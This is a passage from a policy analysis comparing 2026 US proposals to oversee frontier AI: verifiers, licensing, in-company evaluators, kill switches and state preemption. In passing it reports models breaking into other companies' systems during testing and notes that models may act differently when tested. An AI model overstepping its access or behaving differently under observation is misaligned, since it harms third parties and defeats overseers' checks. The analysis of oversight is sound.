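This is much better than what happened in June, when Commerce took two of Anthropic's models offline with an unpublished letter. The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still get around that limit by giving another reason, such as foreigners' access to the model.

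How broad the power is depends on a loose definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. An *imminent* one is a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers any model that poses such a risk now, even if the disaster itself isn't near, and a secretary could apply it to a great many models. The developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, and the court would have to decide.

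Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day each. A very large developer spends an average of at least $9 million a day on AI, so it could afford one ordinary violation but not several at once.

### How good a check the verifiers would be

The July bill requires verifiers to judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It sets no detailed safety standard for models. A model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer had skipped a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster, saving an expected $5 billion. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every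 precaution worth its cost.

The developer would also choose its verifier, and presumably pay it. The market would have perhaps five customers, so a verifier that lost one would lose a fifth of its potential business. The bill includes safeguards against the resulting pressure to please developers. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must revoke its license if models it approved prove too dangerous, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. These are good protections, but revoking a license would be disruptive if only two or three firms held one.

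Supporters liked the bill's auditing requirements best. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the bill, stresses that large developers would need only an audit of whether they followed their own framework, while very large developers would need an expert verifier to judge whether their practices were adequate. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, had some concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower limits on state laws in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

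Verifiers would also need tests that experts trust, which is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a similar plan from OpenAI. It says that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist", so a law requiring them depends on a sequence of work that somebody has to do first. The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules and two other sets of rules. CISA, which already had a staff, still hasn't finished the CIRCIA rule.

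The Commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote, which would avoid the holds that have left CISA without a confirmed director. But the Under Secretary could also be removed quickly. CAISI's head lost the job after four days in April, and nothing in the sponsors' summary would prevent the same from happening here. Enforcement would be more durable because state attorneys general could also sue developers for penalties, so California could keep enforcing the law if a later administration lost interest.

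### Trahan's revision

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. The revised bill keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, but no longer overrides stronger state laws.

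Hashim and colleagues call this bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. That is a weakness, since developers would still write many of their own rules. But the bill may also be the easiest to put into effect, because officials would not have to agree on standards before reporting duties began.

### Approval before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That seems right, since OpenAI waited in June for a "green light" that officials insisted was not a permission. With a license based on legal criteria, developers would at least know what they had to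 show.

The idea has had some Republican support too. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Requiring approval before release suits downloadable models especially well, because nobody can recall them afterward. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the July FRONTIER Act lets developers release a model unless the secretary can justify stopping it.

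The drawback of licensing is the workload for reviewers. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and each review takes 30 days. Those 20 reviews would take 600 days, enough to keep two teams busy all year. If each developer also adjusted a model every week and needed approval each time, there would be about 260 reviews a year, and reviewers would either delay releases or check them less carefully. Whether a licensing law is workable therefore depends heavily on which changes count as a new model.

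A release gate would also come too late to prevent some harm. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during testing, and a model can do harm inside a company for months before the company applies to release it.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is the only one of the three designs with sponsors from both parties, though Maloy is the only Republican.

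Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and that companies currently write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Maloy puts it more mildly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying that developers should "show they've done their homework" and let outsiders check it.

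Resident evaluators would see more than overseers under any other design here. They could watch a model in real use and study its internal activity, which matters when models behave differently in tests. They would not depend on a developer for their fees, although some evaluators would hope to work for one later. But the government would have to recruit them, and the developers can pay far more.

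The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a hospital's systems during a test, the hospital could seek damages without showing that anyone intended it. This is the most direct answer to the externality problem in any of the bills, because it gives developers a financial reason to contain their models even when no inspector is checking. Liability would work well for break-ins but badly for catastrophes, because no developer could pay for the full damage.

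Its most ambitious power is to limit the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power seem enforceable because officials can measure them. A limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure of capability, and companies would have a strong incentive to score poorly on it.

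A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only require CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The bill would not restrict anyone, but CAISI would need much the same information as this tracking would provide before it could set a sensible limit.

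Opponents can fairly object that the SAFE AI Act gives the Commerce Department a great deal of discretion. Commerce would set the standards, run the tests and decide what to block, and its conduct in June was not reassuring. The sponsors promise due process, and developers should want the details of that process before they accept the rest of the Act.

The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators would arrive in about July 2028. Some delay is probably unavoidable, because the government can't hire evaluators until it has money to pay them. Until they arrived, the secretary could stop a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to judge whether that was necessary.

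### Designs that borrow from infrastructure protection

Two other proposals would give CISA a role. The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order emergency shutdowns under rules that CISA would write. The strongest argument for the bill is that it would require companies to build a way to shut down their models in advance, since a shutdown order is useless without one. CISA has also handled emergencies before and works with the hospitals and utilities that a runaway model might damage.

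But CISA has lost about a third of its staff, and it would be judging models that CAISI, not CISA, has tested. The two agencies would have to agree within hours on whether an incident was serious. The bill would also conflict with the July FRONTIER Act, under which only the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders over catastrophic risk. If Congress wants both a kill switch and a Commerce regulator, it would be simplest to require the switch in the Commerce bill and have CISA warn infrastructure owners.

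The other idea is to designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure. This could happen quickly because presidents have assigned sectors by directive since 1998. One department would take the lead for the sector, developers would get a recognized channel for warnings, and CISA's advice on guarding model weights would have an obvious audience.

A critical infrastructure designation would require almost nothing of AI developers. Water has been on the list since the beginning, and GAO still counts no cyber rule specific to it. CIRCIA covers organizations in critical infrastructure sectors, but it mainly requires them to report attacks they suffer, and many AI developers may already fall under the information technology sector. The designation is much better suited to protecting developers from attack than to preventing their models from attacking others.

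Some people would rather copy the power grid, where an industry-funded body drafts standards and a federal commission approves and enforces them. Developers know their systems best, and these standards, unlike voluntary ones, would carry fines. But the grid's industry vote is split among many companies. With five frontier developers, any three could vote down a standard that the most careful one already met. The grid's process is also slow, and its regulator can't write a standard itself. An AI version would need voting members from outside the industry and a regulator that could write the rule if the industry missed a deadline.

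### The White House's December 31 deadline

While Congress debates auditors, the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to engage external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The name is evidently short for the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force Trump announced in October.

The legal basis of the deadline is unclear. No federal law specifically requires developers to hire safety auditors, and the section on frontier models in Trump's June order explicitly did not authorize a mandatory license. The president might be able to invoke the Defense Production Act, as Biden did to obtain safety test results. Or the White House may be expecting developers to comply because they remember Commerce's letter to Anthropic.

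The deadline could put outsiders into these companies about 18 months before the SAFE AI Act would. But about four weeks is very little time to find a competent auditor, especially if several companies are looking at once. The July FRONTIER Act gave developers a year and barred any auditor with a financial stake in the company. Developers that have hired auditors by January may well keep them, but the demand rests on pressure, and this president or the next could quickly drop it.

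### Who gets to override the states

Preemption has changed more than any other part of these bills. The June draft blocked all state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The July bill blocked only new state obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but apparently with no end date. Its sponsors aimed it at the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

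Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow 50 versions of the same rule. One of the July bill's sponsors warned of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Cybersecurity gives this argument some support, since firms do have to write several reports about one incident. The problem is less pressing for frontier AI, because only a few states have laws on it and their requirements are similar.

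Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators for a federal minimum that states could exceed, safety standards set by the government, and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

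If the July bill had passed and Congress had then failed to fund the Under Secretary, developers would no longer have had to follow California's law, and the federal regulator would have had little capacity to enforce the new one. Congress could avoid this by letting preemption of state law begin only when the federal rules are in force, and end if they lapse.

Preemption may return as a way to win Republican votes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined it with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is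 now. Anthropic has promised to reword the section on state laws.

Democrats will control Congress from January, so the opening proposal will probably be tougher. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and probably its next chair, set out six principles for a federal framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department for AI, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

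| Design | Who is in charge | What it could compel | Who looks inside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | CAISI, with $100 million a year | Safety plans, incident reports | Licensed private verifiers | Blocks state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The same, plus emergency orders to stop a model | Private auditors; licensed verifiers at the largest firms | No money or hiring powers |
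| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new Commerce regulator | Evaluations; a halt to dangerous models | Licensed private verifiers | No binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator | Approval before release | Licensed private verifiers | A release gate misses accidents during testing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce, including CAISI | Government safety standards, limits on pace, emergency halts | Government evaluators inside the company | Most measures start after 18 months |
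| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, with rules from CISA | A working shutdown mechanism; emergency shutdowns | Unclear until CISA writes the rules | CISA lacks staff and knowledge of the models |
| Critical infrastructure label | A lead department | Very little | Whoever the developer invites | Doesn't address what a developer's own model does |
| Grid-style regulator | An industry body under a federal commission | Standards backed by fines | The industry body's auditors | A few developers could block strict standards |
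| White House deadline | The Super Intelligence Force | Hiring outside auditors, if developers comply | Auditors the developer hires | Unclear legal basis |
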